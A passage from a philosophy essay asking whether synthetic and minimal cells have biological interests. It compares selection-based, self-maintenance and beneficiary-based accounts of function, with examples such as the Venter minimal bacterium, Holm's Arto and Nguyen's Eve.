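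An entity's ends are explanatorily derivative if we have to mention something outside the entity to explain why it has them. We can't explain why a clock is for telling the time without mentioning the clockmaker. Organisms also have derivative ends. Poison ivy secretes toxins to protect itself, and it does so because animals would otherwise have eaten its ancestors.

One could object that those animals had no plan for poison ivy, whereas the clockmaker did plan the clock. Basl and Sandler answer that this objection confuses what explains a goal with whose goal it is. They imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to incline their child to want to be a musician. The ambition is the child's own, even though the parents' intentions explain it.

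The example shows that a goal can come from someone else's intentions and still belong to the one who has it. It gives less support to the claim that a clock's goal belongs to the clock. The child's ambition is her own because she wants to play music, but a clock doesn't want anything. For Basl and Sandler, only the selection of the clock's parts could make the goal its own, and Taylor would dispute that it does.

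An entity's ends are use-derivative if someone made the entity to serve the ends of others. Basl and Sandler give two examples from breeding. People bred some dogs to catch rats, but breaking such a dog's leg is bad for the dog, not only for the person who wants the rats caught. People bred blueberry bushes for better fruit, but alkaline soil stunts a bush and makes it prone to disease, which is bad for the bush as well as the crop.

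These cases show that an organism made for use can still have its own good, but they are weaker evidence about things people build from scratch. Dogs can suffer, and blueberries had a long history of natural selection before anyone bred them, so even Varner would agree that alkaline soil is bad for a blueberry bush. Arto has no feelings and no such history. Basl and Sandler reply that a thing's good depends on whether it has ends and what they are, not on why someone wanted it to exist. Moosavi defends Taylor with a different sense of "derivative", in which an artefact's ends count as ends only because they serve ours.

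### Ancestors without descent

Varner's verdict on the two plants assumes that the built plant has no history of selection. Elselijn Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, argues that an organism built entirely from scratch would have such a history. She names Basl, Holm, and Douglas and colleagues among those who think such an organism could not have biological functions that come from its history.

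Kingma begins by noting that engineers rarely go straight from an idea to a finished product. They copy earlier models, vary them, drop the failures and keep what works, sometimes without knowing why it works. She imagines a team that follows a published recipe for a simple self-assembling cell, adds some fluorescent molecules and succeeds at the first attempt. Even this cell is a modified copy of an earlier one, which was developed by trial and error.

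The Venter Institute's work fits her description. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that researchers designed a minimal genome from what biologists knew about each gene, but the design did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes in the 2010 bacterium at random to see which it could do without. After four rounds, they had sorted its 901 genes into five groups, from 240 that they never found disrupted to 432 that were often disrupted.

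To show that this kind of selection can give rise to biological functions, Kingma argues that selection by humans is natural selection, since humans are part of nature. Just as flowers evolved nectar that attracts bees, Holstein cows evolved high milk yields that attract human protection and help with breeding. She therefore thinks a Holstein's milk now has the biological function of securing human help. Similarly, wheat husks keep the seeds together for the harvest, whereas other grasses scatter theirs.

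She also argues that a trait can pass down a line without any direct transfer of biological material between the organisms that have it. Seedless watermelons cannot reproduce, so growers make each new generation by crossing two parent lines that have seeds. They keep doing this because people like the result. The success of earlier seedless melons therefore explains why today's melons are seedless, even though none of those earlier melons were their parents. Soldier ants similarly descend from queens that never had a soldier's traits. A built cell could inherit its traits from earlier cells in the same indirect way, through research papers, computer code and the memories of engineers.

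If Kingma is right, an organism could belong to a lineage through a computer file. It would then no longer matter much whether a built cell counts as an organism or an artefact, because selection among earlier versions would give it functions either way. This would remove much of the doubt that Douglas and colleagues found in such cases. Some doubt would remain, because the functions that come from copying can differ from those the designer intended. Suppose engineers design a cell to glow, but laboratories keep remaking one version because it survives freezing. Surviving freezing could then be a function of some part of that cell, even if nobody had planned it or noticed why that version spread.

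Kingma's argument is also weaker for the first living thing at the start of such a series. Its earlier versions would be failed prototypes, some of them never alive. Engineers may have kept a membrane from one prototype to the next because it held together, which would give the membrane a selected effect. But they would not yet have kept anything because it helped a living cell to survive or reproduce. Kingma's conclusions are also about functions, so they don't settle whether a Holstein benefits from giving as much milk as it does.

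### Two thousand generations in a test tube

Once a built organism reproduces, even someone who shares Varner's view may have to accept that its descendants have interests. Natural selection can act on them as soon as they differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) measured how fast selection can change a bacterium with a synthetic genome.

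Researchers compared the 2010 bacterium, which has 901 genes, with JCVI-syn3B, a minimal version that has 493. They kept four populations of each strain and moved 1% of every culture into fresh medium each day for 300 days. Each culture had to double about 6.7 times a day to regain its size, which comes to 1,997 generations over the 300 days.

To measure fitness, the researchers grew each strain for 24 hours alongside a fluorescent version of the 901-gene bacterium and compared how much the two multiplied. Cutting the genome down had reduced fitness by 53%. By the end, the minimal cell's average fitness was 0.998, where 1 is the fitness of the 901-gene strain before it evolved, so the minimal cell had regained nearly all the fitness it had lost. To check that selection was responsible, the researchers ran 100,000 simulations that scattered the observed mutations at random across the genome.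 In the minimal cell, 14 genes had more mutations than chance would predict, including *ftsZ*, which helps the cell divide. Putting a typical *ftsZ* mutation into the original minimal cell raised its fitness by 14%.

A built lineage could therefore acquire new selected effects in less than a year, and many of its parts might acquire them much sooner. Almost every gene in the minimal cell is critical for fitness, so a cell with a broken copy leaves few or no descendants, and selection preserves the working copies from the first divisions. Basl's definition of an end sets no minimum number of generations. On Varner's view, then, a founding cell could have no biological interests while its descendants, a few days later, had some.

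However, the minimal cell already had a history of selection when the experiment began, because its genes are copies of genes that selection had shaped in a natural bacterium. The experiment shows how quickly selection can add to such a history, but not how long an entirely original design would take to acquire one. A cell built up from its molecular components would be a better test. Allen Liu discusses using such cells to study evolution in a section of *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits*.

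Selection after design can also bring back the doubt that design seemed to remove. The minimal cell can live without *ftsZ*, but its designers kept the gene because cells that lack it divide abnormally and are harder to culture. In several populations, selection then favoured mutations that cut the gene's protein short. The shortened protein looks like a defect by the designers' standard but is an improvement by the standard of selection in the test tube. Basl and Sandler count both design and natural selection as sources of ends, but their argument does not establish which should prevail when the two conflict. A technician who repaired the gene would restore what the designers chose but would probably make the cell worse at reproducing.

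## The view that self-maintenance gives an organism its good

When a built cell's membrane tears, the cell leaks, its chemistry slows down, and it can no longer make the material it needs to mend the tear. A technician could see this without knowing anything about the cell's ancestors or designers. On the organisational account, the membrane has a function because the cell and its membrane depend on each other. The philosopher Sune Holm used the same idea to explain what is good for the cell. If he is right, we can work out a cell's interests without asking about natural selection or anyone's design.

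### Closure and differentiation

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) begins with things much simpler than living cells. Heating a layer of liquid enough from below makes billions of molecules rotate together in hexagonal patterns called Bénard cells. The moving molecules create each pattern, and the pattern in turn determines which way they rotate. A candle flame similarly sustains the burning that produces it, by staying hot, vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen.

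Mossio and colleagues call this circular relation organisational closure. A system has closure when a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that produce the pattern depend on each other, so that the system's own activity is one of the conditions for its existence. Such a system can still depend on its surroundings, as a candle flame depends on wax and air.

They think closure explains two features of functions that many philosophers had traced to natural selection. First, what the burning does explains why it is there, because it would stop if it didn't produce a flame. Second, the flame is supposed to do something, in the sense that it has to keep doing it or go out.

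Even so, they deny that the parts of a flame have functions. A flame may contain many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, and we can't distinguish what each part contributes. A system is organisationally differentiated if it produces distinct structures that each help to maintain it in their own way. In a living cell, for example, the membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need replacing.

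Putting closure and differentiation together, Mossio and colleagues say that a part has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the part contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part; and
3. the system is organisationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells, takes waste away and helps keep the body's temperature stable. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive. The body also produces many other structures, such as lungs and kidneys, that help maintain it in different ways. The heart's thumping does not help keep the body going, so it is not a function.

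A part can meet the first condition even if the system would survive without it. People can live without sight, but the eyes still have a function, because a sighted person's ways of finding food and moving around depend on them. Mossio and colleagues use the term "regime of self-maintenance" for each way a system of a certain kind can keep itself going. Someone who loses their sight has to move to a new regime, but every regime available to a human being requires the heart's work of pumping blood to be done somehow.

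### Holm's definition of interests

Varner had said that an organism without feelings has a biological interest in whatever helps fulfil some biological function. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012) proposes that such an organism has a biological interest in X if and only if X contributes to its self-maintenance. Holm imagines an artificial organism, Arto, whose membrane lets in matter that its metabolism uses to keep it alive. Some of that matter goes into repairing the membrane. On this account, Arto has an interest in its membrane continuing to filter.

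The new definition does not use the word "function". McShane (2019) points out in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* that theories like Holm's do more than replace one account of function with another. They base interests on a more basic kind of organisation, which also explains why an organism's parts have functions.

Holm claims that his definition has four advantages over Varner's. The first is that it covers organisms with and without an evolutionary past. He also thinks it is easier to apply. To use Varner's theory, we may need to know what natural selection favoured in an organism's ancestors, which can be hard to discover even for a very simple organism. Holm's definition lets us instead observe how the organism works in its present surroundings.

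His third claim is that organisms have interests in a sense that artefacts do not. A can opener does nothing to keep itself in existence, so a blunt blade is not bad for the can opener. One could object that someone might build a complex robot that maintains itself. Holm replies that the difference between organisms and artefacts is empirical and could disappear, but that it holds for all the past and present artefacts on which people base their intuitions.

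The fourth advantage concerns cases in which a part harms the organism by doing what it was selected for. Holm's example is the oncomouse, a laboratory mouse with a gene that was selected because it causes cancer. He says that on Varner's theory the gene is supposed to cause cancer, although cancer is clearly not in the mouse's interest. But Varner counted only natural selection, and people chose this gene, so the example seems to be a bigger problem for Basl, who also counts design as selection. Holm's own view avoids the conflict because what a part is supposed to do always depends on the survival of the whole organism.

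Holm applied the organisational account to function as well as interests in *Organism and Artifact?* (2013). He discusses "Paley organisms", living systems that arise through intelligent design rather than evolution or a cosmic coincidence. The name refers to William Paley, the theologian who compared organisms to watches and inferred that they must have a maker. Holm argues that selection-based theories can't adequately explain the functions of such organisms' parts, even when those theories cover artefacts as well as organisms, and that the organisational account does better.

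### Why origins stop mattering

Suppose a wild chimpanzee and its artificial twin have identical immune systems. In both animals, the immune system helps maintain the body by fighting infection, and the body makes new immune cells. On the organisational account, fighting infection is therefore the immune system's function in both, even though only the wild chimpanzee has ancestors.

The scientist who deliberately weakened an artificial chimpanzee's immune system did not change what is good for the animal either. Holm wrote his definition for organisms without feelings, but it applies straightforwardly to the chimpanzee's bodily interests. Pneumonia threatens to kill the chimpanzee and a stronger immune system would help it survive, so the chimpanzee has an interest in having one.

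On this view, Douglas and colleagues' argument fails at its first step, because the fact that an artificial organism did not evolve gives no reason to doubt how it ought to function. People could therefore be as sure of what they owe an artificial bacterium as of what they owe a wild one.

On Basl's view, the technician watching a drug-delivery cell dissolve had to find out whether the engineers wanted it to dissolve. On Holm's view, she doesn't need to know this, because dissolving ends the cell's self-maintenance. The cell therefore has an interest in staying whole even if the engineers designed it to dissolve. Similarly, a turkey raised for Christmas dinner does not benefit from dying when the farmer planned.

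The organisational account also makes laboratory work much more useful. The Venter Institute's minimal bacterium kept many genes whose functions its makers could not identify. On this account, a biologist who disables one of these genes and sees which process fails learns directly what the gene does to maintain the cell. If functions came only from design or selection, experiments on the living cell would be indirect evidence at best.

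A small dependence on history remains. Suppose engineers assemble a cell from a ready-made membrane and a set of enzymes. The membrane may help maintain the cell immediately, before the cell has done anything to produce or repair the membrane. Taken strictly, the second condition implies that the membrane has no function until the cell starts maintaining it, perhaps minutes later. Holm's definition of interests does not include this condition, so the cell could have an interest in keeping its membrane even before the membrane has a function.

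### The hurricane's interests

Basl saw no need for Holm's theory because his own also gives Arto interests. The two theories differ on organisms that arise by pure chance. On Holm's theory, these organisms have biological interests as soon as they maintain themselves.

Basl defends his denial that such organisms have teleo-interests with a case from Karen Neander, who imagined winged lions popping into existence. Neander argued that we could not determine the function of the wings without knowing something about their history of selection. But a defender of the organisational account could determine it by watching the lions. If the lions lose heat through their wings and would otherwise die of heatstroke, cooling is a function of the wings. If the wings do nothing to maintain the lions, they have no function. The case counts against this method only if there is some further fact about what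 the wings are for, and it's hard to see what that fact could be when nothing selected or designed them.

Basl's stronger objection is that a hurricane also maintains itself, so if self-maintenance is enough to give something interests, a hurricane has interests in the same sense as a butterfly. Basl considers a natural hurricane a paradigm example of something with no function and no ends. He argues that limiting the theory to living things would be arbitrary, because it would not explain why self-maintenance matters only in living things.

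Holm anticipated this problem and considered two replies. One is to also require organisational differentiation for having interests. This would exclude flames, which do not produce and regenerate distinct structures that depend on each other, while keeping bacteria and oaks. But the requirement was meant to explain why we can assign different functions to different parts, and it isn't obvious why having parts with different functions should make a thing capable of being harmed.

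Holm prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests. He thinks a scientific account of purposes may change our minds about which things have purposes. He also points out that having interests need not make a hurricane morally considerable, but he leaves the moral question for another occasion.

This reply fits poorly with Holm's argument against Varner, which assumes for the sake of argument that a theory is wrong if it gives interests to artefacts such as can openers. Anyone who finds it absurd that can openers have interests is likely to feel the same about hurricanes. A candle flame may even be an artefact, as Basl notes, in which case self-maintaining artefacts have existed for a very long time.

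Basl says that Holm's theory forces us to concede much more than his own. This is too strong, because each theory includes things that the other leaves out. Holm can exclude the corkscrews and cars that Basl's theory includes, since they do not keep themselves going, but he has to accept that weather systems have interests. People who start out thinking that only living things have interests will disagree with part of each theory.

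Separating interests from moral importance also creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect artificial organisms. Moral Prudentialism, as Douglas and colleagues state it, is about the interests of organisms, so it doesn't directly give anyone a reason to spare a candle flame. But if a flame and a yeast cell have interests in the same sense, and for the same reason, we need to explain why only the yeast's interests matter morally. Self-maintenance can't be the explanation, because the flame maintains itself too. Someone who rejects Moral Prudentialism avoids this problem, but then they can't conclude anything about how to treat a yeast cell from being certain of its interests.

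### Panic attacks

Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organisational approach gives functions to too many things, even inside living bodies. His counterexample is panic disorder. A person who is afraid of having a panic attack may notice their heart beating a little fast and take it as a sign that something terrible is about to happen. This frightens them, which makes their heart beat faster. After a full attack, they are even more afraid of the next one. By causing panic attacks, the fear helps create the conditions in which it persists, but hardly anyone would say that causing them is its function.

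Mossio and colleagues could reply that the fear maintains only itself, whereas their first condition requires a part to contribute to the organisation of the whole system. However, they interpret this condition generously, as the example of sight shows. A part can qualify if a particular regime of self-maintenance depends on it, even if the person could survive in another way. Someone with panic disorder may have rearranged their whole life around the fear, avoiding trains and crowded shops and always sitting near the door, and that way of living would not exist without the fear.

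Under the definition, all that matters is whether a part helps to sustain the regime that the person is in. We therefore can't use the definition to say that sight helps a person to get by while fear of panic gets in the way, because that compares how well two regimes serve the person. A defender could add that some regimes are better for us than others, but critics will then suspect that the account assumes a standard of benefit that it was supposed to explain.

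Garson argues that three of the ways defenders have tried to avoid attributing too many functions all fail. But his target is the theory of functions, and the example of panic attacks is less of a problem for Holm's definition of interests. Under that definition, a person has a biological interest in having panic attacks only if they contribute to the person's self-maintenance. They usually do not, so the person usually has no such interest, whatever we decide about their function.

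### A cell in a rich medium

Even if we accept Holm's definition, some organisms' interests will be hard to identify. Minimal cells live in a laboratory medium that supplies many of the molecules other bacteria make for themselves. Suppose a cell can make a certain amino acid but never needs to, because the medium contains plenty of it, and a technician accidentally damages the gene responsible. The damage has no effect while the cell stays in that medium, but the cell would starve in a medium without the amino acid.

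It is unclear whether the technician has harmed the cell. The gene was doing nothing to maintain the cell in its present surroundings, so losing it doesn't seem to set back any of the cell's interests. But if we compare how the cell would do in a range of environments, the damage has left it less equipped to survive. Mossio and colleagues accept that self-maintenance depends on context, and they distinguish parts that are useful to a given individual in a given environment from parts that are indispensable to it. We can apply that distinction once we have chosen an environment, but we can't use natural habitat to choose one for an organism that has only ever lived in a flask.

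The same question arises for a pond bacterium kept in the same flask, although the bacterium, unlike the artificial cell, has a natural habitat. But that habitat is relevant only if history matters, and Holm's theory was meant to do without history. On his account, the doubt therefore applies equally to both cells and gives no special reason to worry about artificial ones.

McShane objects to the emphasis on self-maintenance. Holm says a thing that maintains itself can be harmed, but damage to a thing maintained by something else is apparently not a harm. She sees no reason to believe this. We do not say that only people who support themselves financially can suffer financial harm. Ethicists usually think that depending entirely on others gives people stronger interests.

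Holm can answer part of this objection, because a system that depends on others for supplies can still maintain some of the conditions for its own existence, which is all Holm requires. A baby can't find food, but it digests milk and uses it to grow and repair its body. Likewise, a cell that needs a technician to replace its medium still turns that medium into more cell through its own chemistry.

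The answer becomes less convincing as the technician does more of the work. Suppose a built cell makes its own proteins but cannot make a membrane, so a machine regularly patches the membrane. By Holm's definition, the cell has an interest in the patches, because the membrane helps keep the cell going and the cell still does some of its own maintenance. Now suppose the machine supplies the proteins too, then the energy, until it does everything. At some point the cell stops maintaining itself and so stops having interests, although its contents and activity may look much the same. "At least some" doesn't specify where that point is. McShane would also ask why passing that point should mean that a tear in the membrane no longer harms the cell.

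Holm's definition mentions only the organism's own maintenance, so a sterile cell need not be badly off. Whether reproducing is ever good for an organism is a separate dispute. The functions of reproductive parts are harder to explain, because an organism's seeds or eggs do little to keep it alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, extended the organisational account to these parts by arguing that they help to maintain an organisation that continues from parents to offspring. Reproductive parts then have functions, but the system that benefits outlasts any individual organism. Another theory of function, described in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, includes reproduction, along with survival and development, among the goals that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. On that theory, a laboratory organism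 designed to be sterile might be missing something, or might just lack one of the usual goals.

We also need to know which system is maintaining itself. Engineers could build two strains of bacteria that each make a nutrient the other needs, so that neither can survive alone but together they can live indefinitely. One could count each cell as an individual with its own interests, or treat the mixed colony as the individual and its cells as parts. McShane mentions a similar case in nature, where soil conditions are bad for trees only because they are bad for rhizobia, bacteria that live among the roots and supply nitrogen. A defender of Holm's view has to say which boundary determines what counts as a harm, and why that boundary should matter morally.

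The choice could change the advice to the technician with the dissolving cell. If each cell is an individual, dissolving destroys it, and the technician would protect its interests by stopping the process. But suppose the cells live in a colony where the survivors feed on what the dissolving cells release. If the colony is the individual, some cells may have to dissolve to sustain it, and a technician who saved every cell could starve the colony.

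## The view that functions presuppose a beneficiary

Basl and Holm both derive what is good for a cell from causal facts, though they disagree about which causal facts give it interests. Moosavi thinks this is the wrong way round. She accepts the value-based account, on which every function presupposes a beneficiary. A cell's functions therefore can't give it interests, because something must have interests before the cell's parts can have functions.

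### The stick and the crystals

Some of the best support for this view comes from cases that meet a causal test for function but in which nothing seems to be *for* anything. *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) describes a stick that floats down a stream and brushes against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that pins it to the rock, and while it is pinned it keeps creating the backwash. The stick passes Larry Wright's test for having a function, because the backwash both results from the stick's being there and explains why it stays there. But the stick doesn't seem to create the backwash in order to stay against the rock.

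One could reply that only parts of living things have functions. Nguyen answers in *A Functional Naturalism* by replacing the stick with a branch of a living tree. Over several years the branch grows so heavy that it drops into the water, where its own backwash pins it to the rock, but staying there is still not its function.

Moosavi thinks the stick is also a problem for the organisational account. The objection is weaker there, because a stick does not produce distinct structures that each help to maintain it. The branch belongs to a tree, which does produce such structures, but the branch being stuck against a rock does not help to maintain the tree.

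Bedau's clay crystals challenge the selected-effect account. As Futility Closet's *Evolution Without Life* (2022) summarises the case, a crystal's shape, its growth rate and the conditions under which it splits all affect how fast it multiplies. Over time, "mutations" can produce different "species" of crystal for natural selection to act on. All this could happen on a planet with no life. Some of the crystals' traits would then have selected effects, although it is hard to believe that anything there has a function.

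The difficulty depends partly on what counts as alive. Nguyen points out that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals are alive, and someone who accepts that view might say that crystals have functions after all. Nguyen considers Bedau's view extremely controversial and assumes it is false.

Moosavi's more general point is that we could use "end" for whatever selection favoured and still have to ask whether reaching that end benefits the crystal. A thing may exist today because of what it did in the past, but it doesn't follow that doing it is good for anyone, unless we assume that the thing's existence is good. Similarly, what helps a system persist is good for the system only if persisting is good for it.

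In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tried to identify what is missing. Theorists inspired by cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, had said that a system has a goal if it tends to reach some state from many starting points and despite disturbances. A marble in a bowl fits this definition, since it always rolls back to the bottom, but it has no goal. Making the system more complex doesn't seem to give it one. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

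But if an animal kept its balance with an organ in which something like a marble settled at the bottom of something like a bowl, the organ would have a function, even though the marble would move exactly as before. A marble and bowl would also have a function if people used them to check whether a surface was steady. Bedau concludes that the original marble lacked a function at least partly because no one benefited from its behaviour.

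An animal's balance organ would normally involve benefit, selection and self-maintenance together, so it doesn't show that benefit is the one that matters. The crystals are better evidence because they undergo selection without any obvious benefit.

McLaughlin (2000), in *What Functions Explain*, also holds that a thing can have a function only if it is suitably related to a system that has a good. In a review of the book, Brigandt (2002) says McLaughlin's method is to ask what people presuppose about a thing when they explain it by its function.

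Defenders of the selected-effect account worry that a trait's benefit may be accidental, like the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. Natural selection links a trait's benefits to why it exists, and many of these philosophers see nothing else that could. The subtitle of McLaughlin's book, *Functional Explanation and Self-Reproducing Systems*, suggests another possibility. A body constantly renews itself, so a heart that benefits the body today also helps produce the heart the body will have next year.

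### Who benefits

Moosavi uses the value-based account as a premise in her version of the Function Argument, which runs as follows:

1. Living organisms are goal-directed systems whose parts have functions.
2. Calling something a function presupposes a beneficiary, meaning an entity with a good of its own that benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anyone outside the organism.
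4. The beneficiary of these functions cannot be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.
5. Therefore, all living organisms have a good of their own.

The second premise leaves open who benefits. My eyes are for seeing, but I am the one who benefits when they see. An exercise routine can be meant to make someone fitter even though the routine gains nothing. Moosavi thinks Basl missed this possibility because he assumed that whatever has an end benefits from reaching it. She argues that this assumption implies that both hearts and knives have interests.

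A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, partly because people find transport useful. If an identical object came into existence in a world without people, its engine could still turn its wheels. But if the engine seized up, it would not have failed at anything, because nothing would make any of the object's effects the one it was supposed to have. Individual drivers still do not decide what a car is for, so using one to intimidate cyclists does not make intimidation its function.

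Moosavi says that a car's ends depend *constitutively* on ours, whereas Basl and Sandler discussed causal dependence. Banknotes depend on people in both ways. People cause a note to exist by printing it, but it is money only because people accept it. The note would keep its value if the printing press broke, but not if everyone stopped accepting it.

A heart's ends are also constitutively dependent, since pumping is an end only because it serves the animal. The animal's own ends do not depend on anyone else in this way. Survival is an end for a dog even if nobody else gains from it. This also explains why it sounds odd to ask what a wolf is for, but not what its heart is for. Moosavi takes this explanation from the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who holds that saying a thing has a function implies that something else benefits from what it does.

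### Function as evidence

Douglas and colleagues argue from uncertain function to uncertain interests, which makes most sense if functions produce interests. Moosavi treats functions only as evidence of interests. If an organism's parts have functions that serve nobody else, we can infer that the organism already has a good of its own.

On this view, doubt about function takes away some evidence of an organism's interests, but it doesn't change those interests, and other evidence may still show what they are. A technician who accepts that starving is bad for a cell, and sees that the cell starves without sugar, knows that it has an interest in sugar even if she doesn't know what any of its parts are for. The makers of the minimal bacterium could not say exactly what many of its genes did. This left them unsure which changes to those genes would harm it, but gave them no reason to doubt that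 nutrients were good for it.

Someone might doubt that a built cell's parts have any functions at all. If they doubt this because the cell has no ancestors, the value-based account removes the doubt, since it does not require ancestors. But if they doubt it because they do not know whether the cell can benefit from anything, their uncertainty about its functions comes from uncertainty about its interests.

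Moosavi uses the Merino sheep as an example of an organism that people have shaped for their own use. People bred Merinos to have long wool, so producing wool is an end that the sheep has because of us, and the wool has the function of making cloth. But the sheep also has the ends of staying alive, developing and reproducing, which do not depend on us, and its heart and legs have functions that serve those ends. The two sets of ends can conflict. An unshorn Merino may carry so much wool that it overheats, and then the trait that breeders wanted is bad for the sheep.

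Similarly, if engineers designed the drug-delivery cell to dissolve, dissolving has a function, but the beneficiary is the patient. On Moosavi's view, the engineers' plan therefore gives no reason to think that dissolving is good for the cell. Whether dissolving is bad for the cell depends on whether the cell has an interest in surviving. It does under Holm's definition, whereas Moosavi assumes that we already regard organisms as having ends such as survival.

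The sheep is an easy case because it has feelings and an evolutionary history. Nguyen imagines a harder case, Eve, the first living cell that biologists build entirely from simple molecules. One part of Eve, the metaboliser, takes in resources and uses them to keep the cell going. Natural selection did not produce Eve, but one could say that the metaboliser gets its function from what the biologists intended.

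To rule this out, Nguyen imagines a biologist, Alice, who has built hundreds of such cells. She hits her head and comes to believe that the metaboliser stores information and that the information store runs the metabolism. She still remembers how to arrange the molecules and makes Steve, an exact physical copy of Eve. Nobody intended Steve's metaboliser to run his metabolism, but it keeps him alive, and Nguyen thinks this is clearly its function. Because Eve is physically identical to Steve, he concludes that her metaboliser has the same function, whatever anyone intended.

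Steve is less free of selection than he looks, though. Alice follows her method because it has worked hundreds of times, and it worked partly because this component ran the cells' metabolism. Kingma could call that a history of selection, whatever Alice now believes about the component. Eve has much less history of this kind, but her makers understood what they were building. Nguyen argues from Steve to Eve by assuming that exact copies have parts with the same functions, which Basl would deny. Nguyen admits that he can't persuade someone so committed to selection that they would deny that either metaboliser has functions.

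### Starting from the other end

The Function Argument may seem circular, since it assumes a value-based account of function, on which functions already involve interests. Moosavi replies that philosophers can defend this account on grounds unrelated to environmental ethics. People who deny that plants have interests do not usually deny it because of their views about function. The account also implies only that every function has some beneficiary, so the argument needs further premises to show that the organism is the one that benefits.

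This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but opponents can still resist the conclusion. Someone who is sure that only conscious beings can benefit from anything can accept that functions presuppose a beneficiary and conclude that a bacterium's parts have no functions in that sense. Biologists could still talk about functions, because they might mean selected effects or causal roles. Moosavi herself notes that many philosophers of biology now accept several notions of function. Her argument will therefore persuade only people who are more confident that a bacterium's membrane has a value-laden function than that bacteria cannot benefit.

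She acknowledges that the argument cannot independently establish which entities have interests or what those interests are, and that it fails if the value-based account is false. Many philosophers reject that account because they think science should not refer to value. Its defenders reply that we should look at the explanations biologists actually give and accept value as part of nature if those explanations require it. Wright himself later accepted a value-based view.

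Bedau tries to make the appeal to value less alarming. When he says that water is good for a plant, he means that the plant has interests, that they do not depend on how anyone else values the plant, and that water promotes them. He does not mean that water is just or morally right. We can often find out whether a plant is healthy by examining it. Water also sustains the vortex in a draining bath, but Bedau denies that this is good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests.

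Bedau says that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he does not offer. He therefore gives no answer to a technician who wonders whether her cell is more like the plant or the vortex. But she could wonder the same about a wild bacterium, and nothing in his account makes the question harder for an artificial one.

Even when we agree that an organism has interests, we may need to settle what they are before we can identify its functions. In some species, animals mate once and then die because their adrenal glands release lethal amounts of stress hormones, which presumably help them keep up the effort of mating. Nguyen counts releasing these hormones as one of the glands' functions, because reproducing is good for the animal in one respect even if dying is worse overall. Someone who agrees about how the glands work but thinks that reproducing does nothing for the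 animal itself would have to say that the hormones serve its offspring, or that releasing them is not a function.

### The first of its kind

The natural-goodness view of Philippa Foot, Rosalind Hursthouse and Michael Thompson could explain what an organism's good consists in. As *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?* describes the view, an organism flourishes to the extent that it functions well by the standards of its species. Those standards come from general statements about how members of the species live, such as "wolves hunt in packs". A wolf that cannot keep up with a pack is defective as a wolf, even if zookeepers feed it every day.

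Combining this theory with the value-based account is circular, because the value-based account explains function in terms of goodness and this theory explains goodness in terms of function. Bedau thought such a combination could still be informative, because people can understand goals without noticing that goals involve value. But it doesn't help with an unfamiliar organism unless we have somewhere to start. The natural-goodness view lets us start with how the organism's kind lives.

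The first member of a new kind has no such way of life to be measured against. Suppose a newly built cell has leaked slightly since its first minute. If we describe the kind from this one cell, leaking is part of how such cells live, so the leak cannot be a defect. We could wait and see how its descendants live, but then whether the leak was a defect would depend on what happens after the cell has gone. We could instead treat the engineers' design as the description of the kind, but then the chimpanzee with a deliberately weakened immune system would again count as flourishing while it had pneumonia.

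The link between function and interests therefore looks stronger on the natural-goodness view than on Moosavi's. If an organism's good is simply to function as its kind does, and nobody knows how its kind functions, then nobody knows what is good for it. This doubt applies mainly to founders, because biologists can observe the way of life of later generations.

In *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, Moosavi rejects the standard version of the view because it gives the wrong results for individuals that have adapted in unique ways. A dog born without front legs might learn to hop upright. Dogs run on four legs, so hopping looks like a defect by the standards of its kind, but it is how this dog reaches its food. If hopping can be good for the dog because of its effect on that dog, a leak can be bad for the first cell because of its effect on that cell, regardless of how others of its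 kind live.

In an earlier paper, *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi used the organisational account to defend the idea of functions that serve an organism's flourishing. She later argued that facts about self-maintenance cannot by themselves make anything good for an organism. The two claims are compatible if we can use self-maintenance to identify which effects are good for an organism once we grant that it has a good. The technician could then learn that the leak is bad for the cell by watching how it affects the cell's ability to keep itself going, but only if she already had some other reason to think that things can be good or bad for a cell.

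## The view that only beings with minds are protected

A course of antibiotics can kill billions of bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks their deaths count against taking it. The argument from evolutionary teleology implies that they do. Natural selection shaped wild bacteria, so they have a standard of good functioning under Evolutionary Teleology. A bacterium has an interest in meeting that standard, according to Prudential Functionalism, and this interest gives people a moral reason to protect the bacterium, according to Moral Prudentialism.

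Douglas and colleagues think most people would find this unacceptable, since people ordinarily see nothing wrong with killing the bacteria in their intestines or the weeds in their gardens. The objection doesn't depend on doubt about artificial organisms, so anyone who wants to keep the argument has to change one of these three premises before considering artificial organisms.

### Three ways to leave bacteria out

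Douglas and colleagues consider limiting each premise in turn to "higher organisms", meaning those that could plausibly have moral protections, such as conscious ones.

If Evolutionary Teleology applied only to higher organisms, a bacterium could not function well or badly. Douglas and colleagues reject this restriction because it would split the biological account of function for non-biological reasons. A biologist can explain the functions of a bacterium's flagellum and a fish's tail in the same way. Each spread because it helped earlier organisms move. The fish may be able to feel and the bacterium presumably can't, but that doesn't affect either explanation.

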